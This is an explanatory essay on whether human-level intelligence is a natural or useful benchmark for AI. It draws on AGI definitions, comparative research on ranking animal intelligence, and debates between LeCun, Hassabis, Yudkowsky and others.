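# Is Human Intelligence a Special Benchmark for AI?

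## What does it mean to say that an AI is at human level?

Human-level AI is artificial intelligence that performs as well as people do. The comparison is as old as the field. In 1950 Alan Turing, a pioneer of computing, proposed a test in which a judge exchanges typed messages with an unseen person and an unseen machine and has to decide which is which. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* describes it as the primary benchmark for machine intelligence ever since. AI companies now state their goals in terms of human performance, and forecasters and journalists report progress as distance from it. Whether human performance deserves this place is a matter of dispute. The practical defence of it starts from work:

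1. Developers build AI to do jobs that people now do.
2. To do a job, a machine must perform as well as the people who hold it.
3. So human performance is the target that matters for AI.

The opposing argument starts from the nature of intelligence:

1. The phrase "human level" presupposes one scale on which every intelligent being has a place.
2. No such scale exists: species and machines have different patterns of strength and weakness, not different amounts of one quantity.
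3. So "human level" marks nothing real.

The two arguments overlap little, because the defence from work doesn't depend on any claim about intelligence as such, and the attack on the single scale doesn't depend on any claim about jobs. *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (2025) also separates these questions, treating whether chatbots can replace people at work as a complement to whether they are human-like. Yet the conclusions seem incompatible, since it would be odd to aim at a target that corresponds to nothing real. How far they conflict depends on what people mean by "intelligence", "human level" and "special".

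### Intelligence and ability profiles

The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An agent is anything that takes in information and acts on it, whether a person, a crow or a program. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) counts this definition among the closest to a consensus that researchers have, and *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) notes that it applies equally to humans and machines. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007) Legg and Hutter turned it into a formula:

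Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment (which comes with a goal), and V(π, μ) is how well the agent does there. K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, roughly the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Simpler environments get more weight. An environment with a 10-bit description counts 1,024 times as much as one with a 20-bit description. The sum runs over a vast set of computable environments and gives one number, Υ, for any agent. Researchers can only approximate Υ, because K is not computable.

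The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, start from nearly the same idea of intelligence, the capacity to achieve goals in environments by using information, but draw the opposite conclusion. They argue against the single-scale view, on which all intelligent beings, including animals and machines, can be ranked from least to most intelligent. There are a great many goals and environments, and they see no non-arbitrary way to sort and weigh them all. The two camps disagree about whether there is a right way to combine performance across goals and environments into one measure, but not necessarily about what intelligence is.

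Every being has an ability profile, which is a list of its performance levels on many separate skills. Suppose a machine scores 9 out of 10 at arithmetic and 3 at making sense of a cluttered room, while a person scores 4 and 7. If both skills count equally, the machine averages 6 and the person 5.5. If the second skill counts double, the machine averages 5 and the person 6. Anyone who defends a single scale of intelligence has to hold either that one weighting is correct or that skills rise and fall together so closely that the choice of weighting hardly matters. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to have an uneven profile, far above the human one on some skills and far below it on others.

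### AGI and superintelligence

Narrow AI does one task or a few, sometimes far better than any person. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the chess grandmaster Garry Kasparov in 1997, could only play chess. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do a very wide range of tasks. Most definitions use human abilities to set how wide that range must be. Google DeepMind, an AI laboratory, describes AGI as AI that is at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks. Other definitions require the versatility of a well-educated adult, and OpenAI's charter defines AGI as AI that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work.

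*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including Yann LeCun, 2026) sorts definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI) by two choices. A definition may require that a system can already do the tasks, or only that it can learn to do them. The tasks may be anything, anything important, anything humans can do, or only the important things humans can do. These choices give eight combinations, so two people who agree that AGI has arrived may mean different things. The choice of definition can also matter commercially. Under the agreement that Microsoft and OpenAI revised in October 2025, Microsoft keeps the right to use OpenAI's technology first in its products until OpenAI declares that it has reached AGI, and an expert panel must verify the declaration.

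Generality and human level are separate ideas. Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who holds that AGI has no intrinsic tie to any human characteristic. He says researchers focus on human-level AGI because it gives them something concrete to evaluate. Superintelligence, by contrast, is defined by comparison with humans. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) made the term familiar, uses it for an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest.

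### Which tasks, which people, what price

The claim that an AI is at human level is incomplete without naming the skills being compared. People usually do not require the machine to look like a person or to pass for one. *Human-Level AI* (2014), from AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, notes that people commonly ask for the economically valuable human skills, and sometimes for a smaller set, such as the ability to do AI research. If the standard is to be at least as good as a person at every skill, the first machine to meet it would be much better than people at many of them, because machines do not acquire skills at the same rate. "Human-level" would then be a strange name for it. A looser standard, being competitive with a human, does not help much, because a company may pay more for a microscope than for a worker, even though a microscope has none of the traits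 that make human-level AI interesting.

The meaning of "human level" also depends on which people the AI is compared with. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that "human" is an ill-defined class, since people differ in education, culture and access to tools, and concludes that "human-level" is a sociological comparison and cannot define AGI. Two replies to *Taboo "human-level intelligence"*, a forum post that recommends dropping the phrase, illustrate this vagueness. One reader takes it to mean the average person. Another takes it to mean anything from the 10th percentile of human ability upwards on whatever tasks are under discussion, a standard that a system could meet years before it matched the average person.

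Test scores carry the same ambiguity, though they look more exact. A human baseline is the measured performance of a stated group of people on a test. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions on which specialists average about 70 per cent and the leading models of the time scored 85 to 88. The models beat the specialists' average on these questions, but they might still have fallen short of the best specialists, or of ordinary people at other tasks. Many baselines come from people who were easy to recruit, such as graduate students, colleagues or online crowd workers.

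Romero and colleagues do not want to give up the comparison. They propose to replace the single human score with a position in the whole human distribution, separately for 18 kinds of ability and knowledge. The level of a question is

L = −log_B(p)

where p is the share of the world's population that would answer correctly and B is the base of the scale. With a base of 10, a question that one person in ten can answer sits at level 1, and a question that one in a thousand can answer sits at level 3. The researchers then adjust the base for each ability so that levels on different scales correspond to comparable shares of humanity. "Human level" becomes a spread of values on each scale, and an AI can stand above most people on one and below most on another. The weak point is p. Nobody has tested a fair sample of the whole world, so the researchers ask a language model to extrapolate from the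 groups that did take the tests.

Definitions of human level also differ on whether cost matters. An AI that could do everything a person can do, but cost ten billion dollars a year to run, would be at human level in one sense but too expensive to replace anyone. AI Impacts therefore distinguishes human level at any cost from human level at human cost. Even the expensive kind is relevant to how people would react to such a machine and whether it might do harm, while the cheaper kind is relevant to wages and economic growth. Surveys of AI experts in 2016 and 2022 included cost in their definition of "high-level machine intelligence", which exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The definition excludes tasks for which being human is itself a qualification, such as serving on a jury.

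An AI can be at human level without thinking as people do. *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (2025) distinguishes human-like intelligence, which works by processes comparable to ours, from human-level intelligence, which achieves comparable results. A system may also be human-like without reaching human level.

### The line from mouse to machine

Many people picture human level as a point on a line. In the essay *My Childhood Role Model*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky writes that in everyday life the scale of intelligence seems to run from the village idiot to Einstein. His diagram puts a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein close together near the left end of a line that continues far to the right. *Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015), a review of Bostrom's 2014 book, notes that Bostrom follows Yudkowsky here. In a later talk, excerpted online by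 the existential-risk research centre CSER, Bostrom describes AI moving along this line. It starts at zero, reaches the mouse after many years of work, the chimpanzee after many more, and then the village idiot, and it continues past human level, overtaking the physicist Ed Witten a few moments later.

The line makes claims about both order and spacing. Ranking a mouse below a chimpanzee and a chimpanzee below a person only requires knowing which of any two is more intelligent. Saying that the village idiot is much closer to Einstein than to the chimpanzee also requires some measure of how far apart minds are. Yudkowsky judges this distance by the design of the brain, and Einstein and the village idiot both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum. But similar brains may achieve very different things. When the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw the diagram at a conference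 in 2006, he objected that Einstein should be "way off on the right". AI Impacts' *Making or breaking a thinking machine* also rejects the inference that because human brains are nearly identical, human abilities span a narrow range that AI would cross very quickly.

If minds are ranked along a single line of intelligence, forecasts of AI progress depend on how much of the line humans occupy. Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) describes the forecast that a narrow human range would support: if AI reached the level of a mouse in 2020 and a chimpanzee in 2030, it might reach the average person on 1 January 2040 and Einstein the next day. If the range is wide, AI could spend decades better than some people and worse than others. Critics such as Kevin Kelly, in The Technium's *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, reject the single line altogether.

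Bostrom places intelligence on a single scale and treats the human level as an ordinary point that AI passes as it advances. Someone can therefore believe in a single scale of intelligence and still deny that the human level is special.

### Three senses of "special"

Human level would be special in the strongest sense if it were a natural dividing line, with minds above it different in kind from minds below it, whether or not anyone cared about the difference. The freezing point of water is such a line, because water below it would be solid even if nobody had ever measured temperature.

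A target can be useful without marking a natural boundary. Romero and colleagues mention horsepower, the unit James Watt used to compare very different sources of power. Nothing changes inside an engine when its output passes one horsepower, but horsepower was still the right figure for a mine owner who had horses to replace. Human performance might similarly give developers and employers a standard based on what the machine is for.

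Human level might also be a point at which the consequences of AI change. The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine able to surpass every intellectual activity of any person could also design better machines than people can, because designing machines is one of those activities, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Bostrom expects further profound issues once machines have enough general intelligence to substitute for humans in all areas. If such a change comes, it need not come exactly at human level. *Taboo “human-level intelligence”* points out that an AI certainly need not be a great composer, or better than all people in every discipline, to be dangerous.

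The answer may depend on which sense is meant. The objection that intelligence has no single scale applies most directly to human level as a dividing line. It applies to human level as a target only if a job cannot supply its own standard. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) takes the stronger position that human-level intelligence is "neither a neutral target nor a single threshold". The work argument does not bear on the dividing line, and its case for the target faces an objection that does not depend on theories of intelligence. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, writing for the OECD, points out that a new technology often transforms a whole process instead of doing what people did in it, so human-level scores may be irrelevant to whether a machine replaces anyone.

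## Can animal species be ranked on one scale of intelligence?

*Early comparative psychology*, part of an online textbook, traces the idea of ranking species in a line, from mouse to chimpanzee to person, back nearly 2,400 years to Aristotle's *scala naturae*, or scale of nature. From Darwin's day until about the 1930s, comparative psychologists, who study how the minds of different species differ, assumed that animals form a continuum from least to most intelligent, which they called the phylogenetic scale. Such a continuum would at least give "human level" a place in an order that exists independently of AI, but if there isn't one, the mouse and the chimpanzee are poor milestones for AI.

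### Rungs and branches

The scale was still in use in the 1960s. In 1965 the psychologist M. E. Bitterman compared how different animals learn and observed that turtles behaved like fish on visual problems. He concluded that new ways of learning appear earlier in spatial tasks "as we ascend the phyletic scale". Four years later William Hodos and C. B. G. Campbell objected that living animals do not form any such scale.

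Their argument, as the textbook author Russ Dewey presents it, is that species evolved along separate branches. Cats did not descend from rats, nor humans from chimpanzees. These lineages have evolved independently for millions of years, so there is no reason to expect the abilities of rats, cats, monkeys and humans to form a smooth progression, in which a slightly smarter rat would think like a cat and a smart monkey would think like a dull human. Kevin Kelly makes the same point in The Technium with a chart in which life begins at the centre of a disk and branches outward. All living species sit on the rim, and cockroaches and bacteria are as highly evolved as people.

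Living species are branches of a tree, which is a good reason not to expect them to fall in a single order of intelligence, but it doesn't rule one out. Zoologists can still rank species by weight, and they could rank them by intelligence too if the same species came out ahead whatever the task.

Some psychologists also wanted to keep a modified scale of nature. Greenberg, replying to Campbell and Hodos, defended one made up of "integrative levels", on which greater complexity is a sign of evolutionary progress. Ranking animals by complexity has the same difficulty, since a more complex animal need not be better at everything. Experiments are needed to find out whether some animals are better at nearly everything.

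### What a failed test shows

In the 1980s the psychologist Euan Macphail proposed that vertebrates other than humans do not differ in general intelligence. He meant this as a null hypothesis, a claim to hold until evidence overturns it. It is surprisingly hard to refute, even for a goldfish and a chimpanzee, because an animal can fail a test for many reasons other than low intelligence. *The evolution of general intelligence* (Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik, 2017) lists several that Macphail raised. One species may beat another because it is less afraid of the testing room, more eager for the reward, sharper-sighted or more active.

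In 1968, Davis and Leary tested whether several kinds of primate could work a piece of food off a bent wire. Most of the squirrel monkeys never tried. Counting that as failure would have ranked squirrel monkeys last for a reason that may have had nothing to do with intelligence.

Within one species, researchers can check for such influences. Burkart and colleagues describe a study of 43 mice that took six learning tests and 21 further measurements, including swimming speed, grip strength and reactions to stress. Some mice tended to learn well across the tests, and fear, general activity and physical ability didn't explain why. The good learners also explored more, but when other experimenters gave mice anti-anxiety drugs, the mice explored more without scoring any better.

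Nobody can do the equivalent for a lemur and a gorilla, but researchers can compare species on many different tasks. A quirk of the apparatus that handicaps a species in one task is unlikely to handicap it in all of them.

### The order among primates

In *Do some taxa have better domain-general cognition than others?*, Deaner, van Schaik and Johnson (2006) accept that ranking animals on a one-dimensional scale of intelligence is flawed. They ask the narrower question of whether some primates do better than others across a wide variety of tasks that call for flexible behaviour. They chose primates because most rely on sight and have good control of their hands, so the same procedures suit nearly all of them.

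They searched the literature up to February 2001 and kept nine kinds of task, including getting food past an obstacle, picking out the one string in a tangle that leads to food, and using tools. These tasks included 30 procedures and covered 24 genera (groups of closely related species, so all macaques count together). They pooled results only where the procedures were nearly identical, and left out infants, animals reared in isolation and tasks without a reward. In one procedure, seven apes of the genus *Pan* (chimpanzees and bonobos) did better than 16 macaques on all 40 kinds of bent-wire problem.

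Each procedure produced a ranking of the genera that took part. Deaner and colleagues then used a statistical model to test whether the same genera led throughout, as they should if some primates have better general-purpose abilities. If primate minds are instead bundles of specialised skills, a genus should excel at particular kinds of task. The results favoured general-purpose differences. Genera differed in overall performance, with the great apes significantly outperforming every other group, and no genus stood out on particular kinds of task. According to Burkart and colleagues, a single general factor correctly predicted 85 per cent of the rankings.

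This is probably the best evidence against Macphail's hypothesis, at least for primates. It supports a broad ranking much better than an exact one, because eight of the 24 genera appear in only one procedure each, and more data could easily change their places. Using a variety of tasks also does not remove every confound, since a species that is nervous around people will be nervous in all the tests. Deaner and colleagues argue that no such confound readily explains the pattern.

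Reader, Hager and Laland reached a similar result using reports of primate behaviour instead of test scores. They compiled cases of innovation, social learning, tool use, deception and extractive foraging (getting at hidden or enclosed food) for 62 species. Species with many reports of one behaviour tended to have many reports of the others, and according to Burkart and colleagues, a single factor explained 65 per cent of the variance. The ranking of species also agreed to some extent with the one from laboratory tests.

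If primates do have a rough order, a physical measure that matches it would be useful. Deaner and other researchers followed up in *Bigger is smarter* (2007) by comparing the primates' performance with measures of their brains. Scientists had generally corrected brain size for body size because they assumed that a large animal needs a large brain just to run its body. The researchers found that uncorrected brain size predicted performance better.

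Deaner did not think this settled the matter. He said in a news release from Grand Valley State University that the data covered too few species, and that some correction for body size is probably necessary. Men generally have larger brains than women, but there are no consistent sex differences in IQ. Ranking species by brain size alone puts lemurs below apes, as most people would expect, but it also puts people below elephants and whales.

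### Beyond the primates

In 2014 Evan MacLean and colleagues compared 36 species, including birds and rodents as well as primates. *The comparative science of “self-control”* describes their method. They gave 567 animals two tasks that require an animal to hold back an obvious response:

- In the A-not-B task, the animal learns that food is always in one place. On the last trial it watches the food move to another place. Searching in the old place is an error.
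- In the cylinder task, the animal learns to take food from an opaque cylinder by reaching round to the open side. The experimenter then swaps in a transparent cylinder. Reaching straight for the visible food, and hitting the wall, is an error.

Brain volume, again not corrected for body size, best predicted a species' success. The size of its social groups did not predict it strongly. This seems to extend the ranking found in primates to a much wider range of animals.

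Later work has weakened that reading. The sample was mostly primates and other mammals, with very few birds, as *Are parrots poor at motor self-regulation* points out. When other researchers tested more birds, the link with brain size did not hold. *Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation* reports that these birds did about as well as great apes, despite having far smaller brains. Brain size may rank species within a group of relatives but be useless for comparing distant ones, such as a crow and a gorilla.

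The link between brain size and performance may not even hold across mammals. *Self-control has a social role in primates, but not in other mammals* (2025) reanalyzes MacLean's data and finds that only anthropoids (monkeys and apes) scored better than chance on the A-not-B task, in which an animal chooses among three cups. Lemurs and their relatives did not, and neither did rodents or birds. Performance rose with brain size among the anthropoids (p < 0.01), but the other mammals showed no sign of this link (p = 0.71). The analysis included only three species of bird and one of rodent, so it can hardly show that birds or rodents in general lack the ability, and it cannot support a general ranking of rodents below apes.

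It is also not entirely clear what the tasks measure. Researchers call not reaching for food behind a transparent wall "motor self-regulation". Self-control in the stricter sense means turning down a small reward now for a larger one later, which is more demanding. Great apes, crows and parrots will all wait longer for a better reward than most other animals tested. So when a parrot does badly on the cylinder task, the task may be a poor measure of its self-control, which is the problem Macphail raised.

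MacLean and colleagues also found that species with more varied diets did better, particularly among primates. But *Inhibitory control tests in non‐human animals* (2025), a review of how reliable and valid these tests are, cites a study of pheasants in which the birds that did worse had more varied diets. A pattern found across species may fail, or reverse, among individuals of one species.

### General factors in animals

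Claims about "general intelligence" in animals can concern differences between individuals of one species or differences between species, and only the second kind bears directly on whether species can be ranked. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Psychologists summarise this with a general factor, *g*, a single statistical variable that accounts for much of the correlation between test scores. Burkart and colleagues use a small *g* for a factor that describes differences between individuals of one species, and a capital *G* for a factor that describes differences between species.

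They find good evidence for *g* in mice, where it typically explains 30 to 40 per cent of the variation in scores, compared with usually about 40 per cent in people. A mouse's *g* also predicts how well it does on reasoning tests, such as working out by elimination what a new item means.

The results for chimpanzees conflict. One team gave 99 chimpanzees 13 tasks and found a general factor, which was partly heritable and held up when 86 of them retook the tests two years later. Another team gave 106 chimpanzees 15 tasks from nearly the same battery and found no single factor, but it also found none in 105 human children. A general factor in people is among the most replicated findings in psychology, so its absence from the children's scores suggests that the battery or the analysis could miss one.

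Poirier, Kozlovsky and colleagues (2020), in *How general is cognitive ability in non-human animals?*, are more sceptical. They collected 555 correlations between animals' scores on pairs of cognitive measures. The average was 0.185 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.087 to 0.287). A correlation of 0.185 means that one score accounts for only about 3 per cent of the variation in the other. They conclude that support for general intelligence in animals is relatively weak, and that reducing many scores to one factor can give spurious results when done incorrectly.

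It may seem odd that a factor can explain a third of the variation in test scores when the tests hardly predict one another. The arithmetic shows how. If an animal takes k tests, and every pair of tests has the same correlation r, the share of the variance that falls to the first factor in the usual analysis (principal component analysis) is

share = (1 + (k − 1) × r) / k

The standard battery for mice has five tests. With five tests and a correlation of 0.185, the share is 1.74 / 5, or 35 per cent, which is in the middle of the range that Burkart and colleagues report for mice. If the five tests were uncorrelated, the share would still be 20 per cent. With 12 tests, a share of 40 per cent requires an average correlation of about 0.35. So a mouse study with five tests and a human study with 12 may report similar percentages even though the human scores are much more strongly correlated.

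The average may be low because the tests are noisy. A mouse that scores well on Monday may score badly on Tuesday, which makes the correlations between tests look weaker than they are. If half the variation in each test were noise, a true correlation of 0.37 would show up as 0.185. Poirier and colleagues' figure is therefore compatible with either a weak general factor or a moderate one that researchers have measured badly.

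Newer studies have not resolved this. Flaim and Blaisdell (2024), in *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)*, report a general factor in another bird, the pigeon. *Age-related effects on a hierarchical structure of canine cognition* reports a common factor in dogs, but describes it as so far "only a statistical construct" that needs validation before anyone can treat it as a candidate for general intelligence.

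Even if every species had a strong *g*, it could not be used to rank them against each other. A general factor describes how the members of a population vary, so a mouse with a high *g* is clever compared with other mice. *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* points out that the factor does not measure how general any one member's abilities are. The paper adds that ability scores estimated from one population are not properly comparable with scores from another, even when both populations took the same tests.

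Species could also be ranked without differing in a single underlying quantity. Suppose that lemurs have skill A, macaques have A and B, and chimpanzees have A, B and C. Chimpanzees will then do at least as well as macaques on any mixture of tests of these skills, and macaques at least as well as lemurs. A statistician would find a strong *G*, even though chimpanzees would have more separate skills rather than more of a general ability. Burkart and colleagues consider this possibility and think it unlikely, because *G* correlates with brain size in primates, and there would be no reason to expect that if the skills were nested by chance. If they are wrong, primates can be ranked, but there is no scale of intelligence on which to measure how far apart they are.

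### Apes and children on the same tests

Comparing people with other animals matters most for the idea of "human level". In 2007 Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged about two and a half. Some tasks concerned the physical world, such as remembering where a reward is, judging which of two quantities is larger or choosing a suitable tool. Others were social, such as learning from a demonstration, following someone's gaze or understanding what a person is trying to do.

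The children and the chimpanzees did equally well on the physical tasks, and both did better than the orangutans. But the children did better than both kinds of ape on the social tasks.

No species did better than the children overall, so in a loose sense the children rank first. But their lead over the chimpanzees depends on the choice of tasks, and would range from nothing on only physical tasks to a large gap on mostly social ones. This is the same weighting problem as in the example of the machine and the person. The comparison was also slightly uneven, because members of the children's own species gave the social cues and the children were far from grown up. Adults would presumably do much better on the physical tasks too, though part of that advantage comes from schooling and from knowledge that other people worked out. Whether humans crossed some threshold that apes did not is a separate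 dispute.

Other studies that give several species the same tasks have found less evidence of a single scale than the surveys of published results. Burkart and colleagues describe a study of 23 great apes (chimpanzees, bonobos, gorillas and orangutans) that found no general factor, although some individuals did consistently well. *A Modular Mind?* (2012) reanalysed the scores of 99 animals from seven primate species on 17 tasks and also found no general factor. It cites a comparison of long-tailed macaques and olive baboons in which the two species differed only on particular kinds of task.

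These results may differ from Deaner's only because they cover a narrower range of species. Great apes perform similarly overall, and the habits of particular species can hide small general differences. Chimpanzees and orangutans, for instance, are more inclined than gorillas and bonobos to pull food out of things, which helps with some tasks and not others. The surveys range from lemurs to apes, and a wider spread of species makes a general factor look stronger. Similarly, weight predicts the winner of a fight between a child and a heavyweight boxer better than between two heavyweights. The evidence supports the claim that great apes outperform lemurs on most laboratory tasks, but it gives much less reason to rank chimpanzees above orangutans instead of describing what each does well.

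### How far the order extends

In The Technium, Kelly challenges people who believe in a single scale of intelligence to rank eight animals, among them a squirrel, an octopus, a gorilla and a blue whale, and says that no scientific evidence of such an order exists. He is right about a list this mixed, because it is hard to think of a task that a gorilla and a blue whale could attempt on equal terms. The studies of primates worked because their subjects have similar eyes and hands, and few known specialised skills.

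Evolution has also produced specialized skills. Animals that store food may have an excellent memory for places without being better at anything else. Kelly gives the example of squirrels, which he says remember the locations of several thousand acorns for years, far beyond what people can do. If squirrels are better at this and gorillas are better at using tools, which species ranks higher depends on how much weight each skill gets.

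Kelly goes too far, though, if he means that animals cannot be ranked at all. Great apes outperform other primates across many tasks, which supports ranking apes above monkeys. The evidence is much weaker for a single scale that runs from rodents through primates to machines. That scale would need one measure that applies to all three, even though a machine shares no ancestors with the animals and need not have eyes or hands.

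## Is human intelligence general, or specialised for human problems?

Even if animals can't be ranked on a single scale of intelligence, people do things that no other animal comes close to doing. Researchers disagree about whether this makes human intelligence general. If it is general, human level might be a natural dividing line. If people are only good at the problems humans happen to face, human intelligence is one specialised set of abilities among many.

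### The civilisation threshold

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares defend a dividing line between human and chimpanzee intelligence in *Is “human-level intelligence” a meaningful concept?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They point out that humans built a technological civilisation, while chimpanzees don't write even bad scientific papers. Nor has anyone found evidence that *Homo erectus* tried and failed to build nuclear reactors two million years ago. Human and chimpanzee brains are biologically similar, so our ancestors seem to have crossed some threshold after the two lineages separated. Yudkowsky and Soares use "human-level intelligence" to mean whatever quality allows humans to build and maintain a technological civilisation.

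This argument does not depend on a single scale of intelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine aliens with roughly our technology who swim better than people but walk worse, or who are better at chess but worse at mathematics. There may be no answer to whether these aliens are more or less intelligent than humans, but they are clearly on the same side of the threshold as humans. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that "human level" is a poor label, since one could just as well ask whether humans are "alien level", but they insist that people need some word for what lies beyond the threshold.

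The argument shows that the two species have achieved very different things, but it doesn't identify the cause. Our species is about 300,000 years old, and writing is about 5,000 years old. There were no cities, ironworking or books 50,000 years ago, although people presumably had much the same brains as they do now. If those brains were enough for civilisation, something else has to explain why it took so long.

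### Cultural learning

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich is a leading advocate of a rival explanation, cultural learning, which holds that humans owe their success mainly to knowledge that accumulates over generations, and much less to individual reasoning power. For example, someone finds a better way to harden a spear, and others copy it, often without knowing why it works. Their children start with the improved method. After enough generations, the group has tools that none of its members could have invented alone. Even a trained engineer alone in a forest would probably not get far towards smelting iron.

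A small difference in how well a group preserves its knowledge can have enormous effects. Suppose each generation improves its methods by 1 per cent and passes everything on. After 1,000 generations, or about 25,000 years, the methods are roughly 21,000 times as good. A group of equally clever people whose discoveries die with them would not have improved its methods at all. Cultural learning also predicts a threshold, because knowledge accumulates only if each generation adds more than it loses. But a group could cross this threshold without any jump in how well its members reason.

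Small children match chimpanzees on physical problems but beat them on social ones, which fits this explanation, though tests of toddlers reveal little about what adult reasoning contributes. But chimpanzees raised in human homes have not learned anything close to what a child learns, so living among knowledgeable people is not enough without a mind that can absorb what they know. The two explanations are therefore compatible, since the ability humans gained may have been largely the ability to learn from each other.

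### A machine trained on human culture

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from a huge amount of human writing. If accumulated knowledge made the difference between humans and chimpanzees, this training gives a model much of what made humans powerful, and the model can retain more knowledge than any one person could. It would still have to add to that knowledge to keep a civilisation advancing. If individual reasoning made the difference, a model could learn everything humans have written and still lack the reasoning ability that produced it.

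In mid-2025, Yudkowsky and Soares guessed in If Anyone Builds It's *Isn't ChatGPT already a general intelligence?* that GPT-5, then OpenAI's leading model, was less general at reasoning than a human child. They thought it had memorised a far greater volume of shallow patterns, while a child does comparable tasks with "deeper mental gears". They did not know whether greater scale would close the gap or whether that would take new algorithms. Newer models have since replaced GPT-5, so their guess is weak evidence about current systems, but the distinction between memorised patterns and deeper reasoning still matters.

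Yann LeCun, one of the best-known critics of language models, draws a similar distinction. The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity in the foothills of the singularity* reports his view that current language models are not intelligent, because intelligence is the ability to solve new problems without prior training, not accumulated knowledge. This standard is demanding for people too, since most people who can do calculus learned it from others and very few could have invented it.

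Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of the AI laboratory DeepMind, has proposed testing whether an AI model can reproduce Einstein's discoveries from the knowledge that preceded them, which would help to separate inherited knowledge from original reasoning. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial Generative Intelligence may be on horizon in 5-10 years*, he suggested in February 2026 that researchers train a model only on knowledge up to 1911 and see whether it arrives at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. 程 (2026), in *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了*, describes another version, in which the machine receives only science from before 1901 and has to derive Einstein's 1905 papers.

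A model that passed would show that it can do much more than repeat what people already know. A failure would be harder to interpret. Almost everyone alive in 1911 failed to discover general relativity, so the test sets a standard far above ordinary human ability. Current models also learn from much more text than exists from before 1911, whereas Hassabis points out that the brain does not need to take in the whole internet to understand things. A model might fail the test because it had too little to read, even if it could reason well given more.

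### The case that people are specialists

Goldfeder, LeCun and colleagues deny that human intelligence is general in any meaningful way. They consider two arguments that it is. One is that an educated adult can do many different things, such as plan, move about and think abstractly. The other is that humanity as a whole can specialise in seemingly anything, from medicine to plumbing. They reply that both arguments are circular, because both rely on defining generality as the range of human abilities, which makes humans general by definition.

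Part of their case is Moravec's paradox, named after the roboticist Hans Moravec. Tasks that people find easy, such as walking, are hard for computers, while some that people find hard, such as chess, turned out to be much easier. LeCun's version is that computers mastered calculus decades ago, but robots still cannot do what any cat can. Evolution shaped humans for survival in the physical world, so the abilities that come most naturally to us are the ones our ancestors most needed, however complicated they are. How hard a task feels to us is therefore a poor guide to how hard it is for a machine. The paradox shows that human abilities are uneven, but it doesn't show that we have only a few of them.

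Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player of all time, is good at chess only by human standards, since it is not particularly hard to write a program that plays far better. On a podcast, LeCun explained that people lack the memory to search through the branching tree of possible moves. Other animals have abilities that people lack, such as echolocation, the use of echoes to locate objects.

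They propose that researchers give up AGI as a goal and aim for "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence", meaning AI that can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and to do useful tasks that humans cannot. It need not start out with all these skills, and progress would be measured by how quickly a system learns new ones. They expect specialised systems to reach this goal first, and argue that different AIs should handle protein folding and laundry, for example.

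This proposal still relies partly on the human benchmark. Testing whether a system exceeds humans at any task humans can do requires knowing how well humans do those tasks. Goldfeder and colleagues also leave open how to decide which other tasks are useful, though they mention economic value and agreement within society, both of which depend on what people want. They accept human performance as a reference point in early development but object to making it the final target, because systems can surpass people without imitating them, for example by learning from games against themselves.

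Some of the disagreement is about words. In a talk transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, LeCun calls AGI "kind of a misnomer" because human intelligence is "quite specialized". But he accepts that machines will eventually surpass people in every domain where people are intelligent. A commenter on the forum post *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety* notes that most people would call such machines AGI.

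### General or universal?

LeCun's dismissal of general intelligence on the podcast led to a public argument with Hassabis in December 2025, in which Elon Musk sided with Hassabis. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* quotes Hassabis's reply that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Universal intelligence would mean acting well in every environment that a computer could simulate. Hassabis uses "general intelligence" to mean an architecture that could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He says that human brains are general in this sense because they are approximate Turing machines. A Turing machine is an idealised computer with unlimited memory that can carry out any computation that another computer can.

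Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people have neither kind of intelligence. They doubt that brains are approximate Turing machines, but their argument doesn't depend on that doubt. They argue that people have limited time, memory and attention, and within those limits can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. Human intelligence feels general to people because they cannot perceive their own blind spots.

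Some arithmetic shows how small this fraction is. Imagine a rule that takes 100 yes-or-no facts and gives a yes-or-no answer. There are 2^100, or about 10^30, possible combinations of facts. Each combination can get either answer, so there are 2^(2^100) possible rules. Nearly all of them follow no pattern, so the only way to state one of these is to list its 10^30 answers, which is more than all the computers on Earth could store.

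People therefore cannot learn most possible rules, but neither can any computer, animal or alien. If that makes humans specialised, then everything finite is specialised, and the word no longer distinguishes a person from a chess program.

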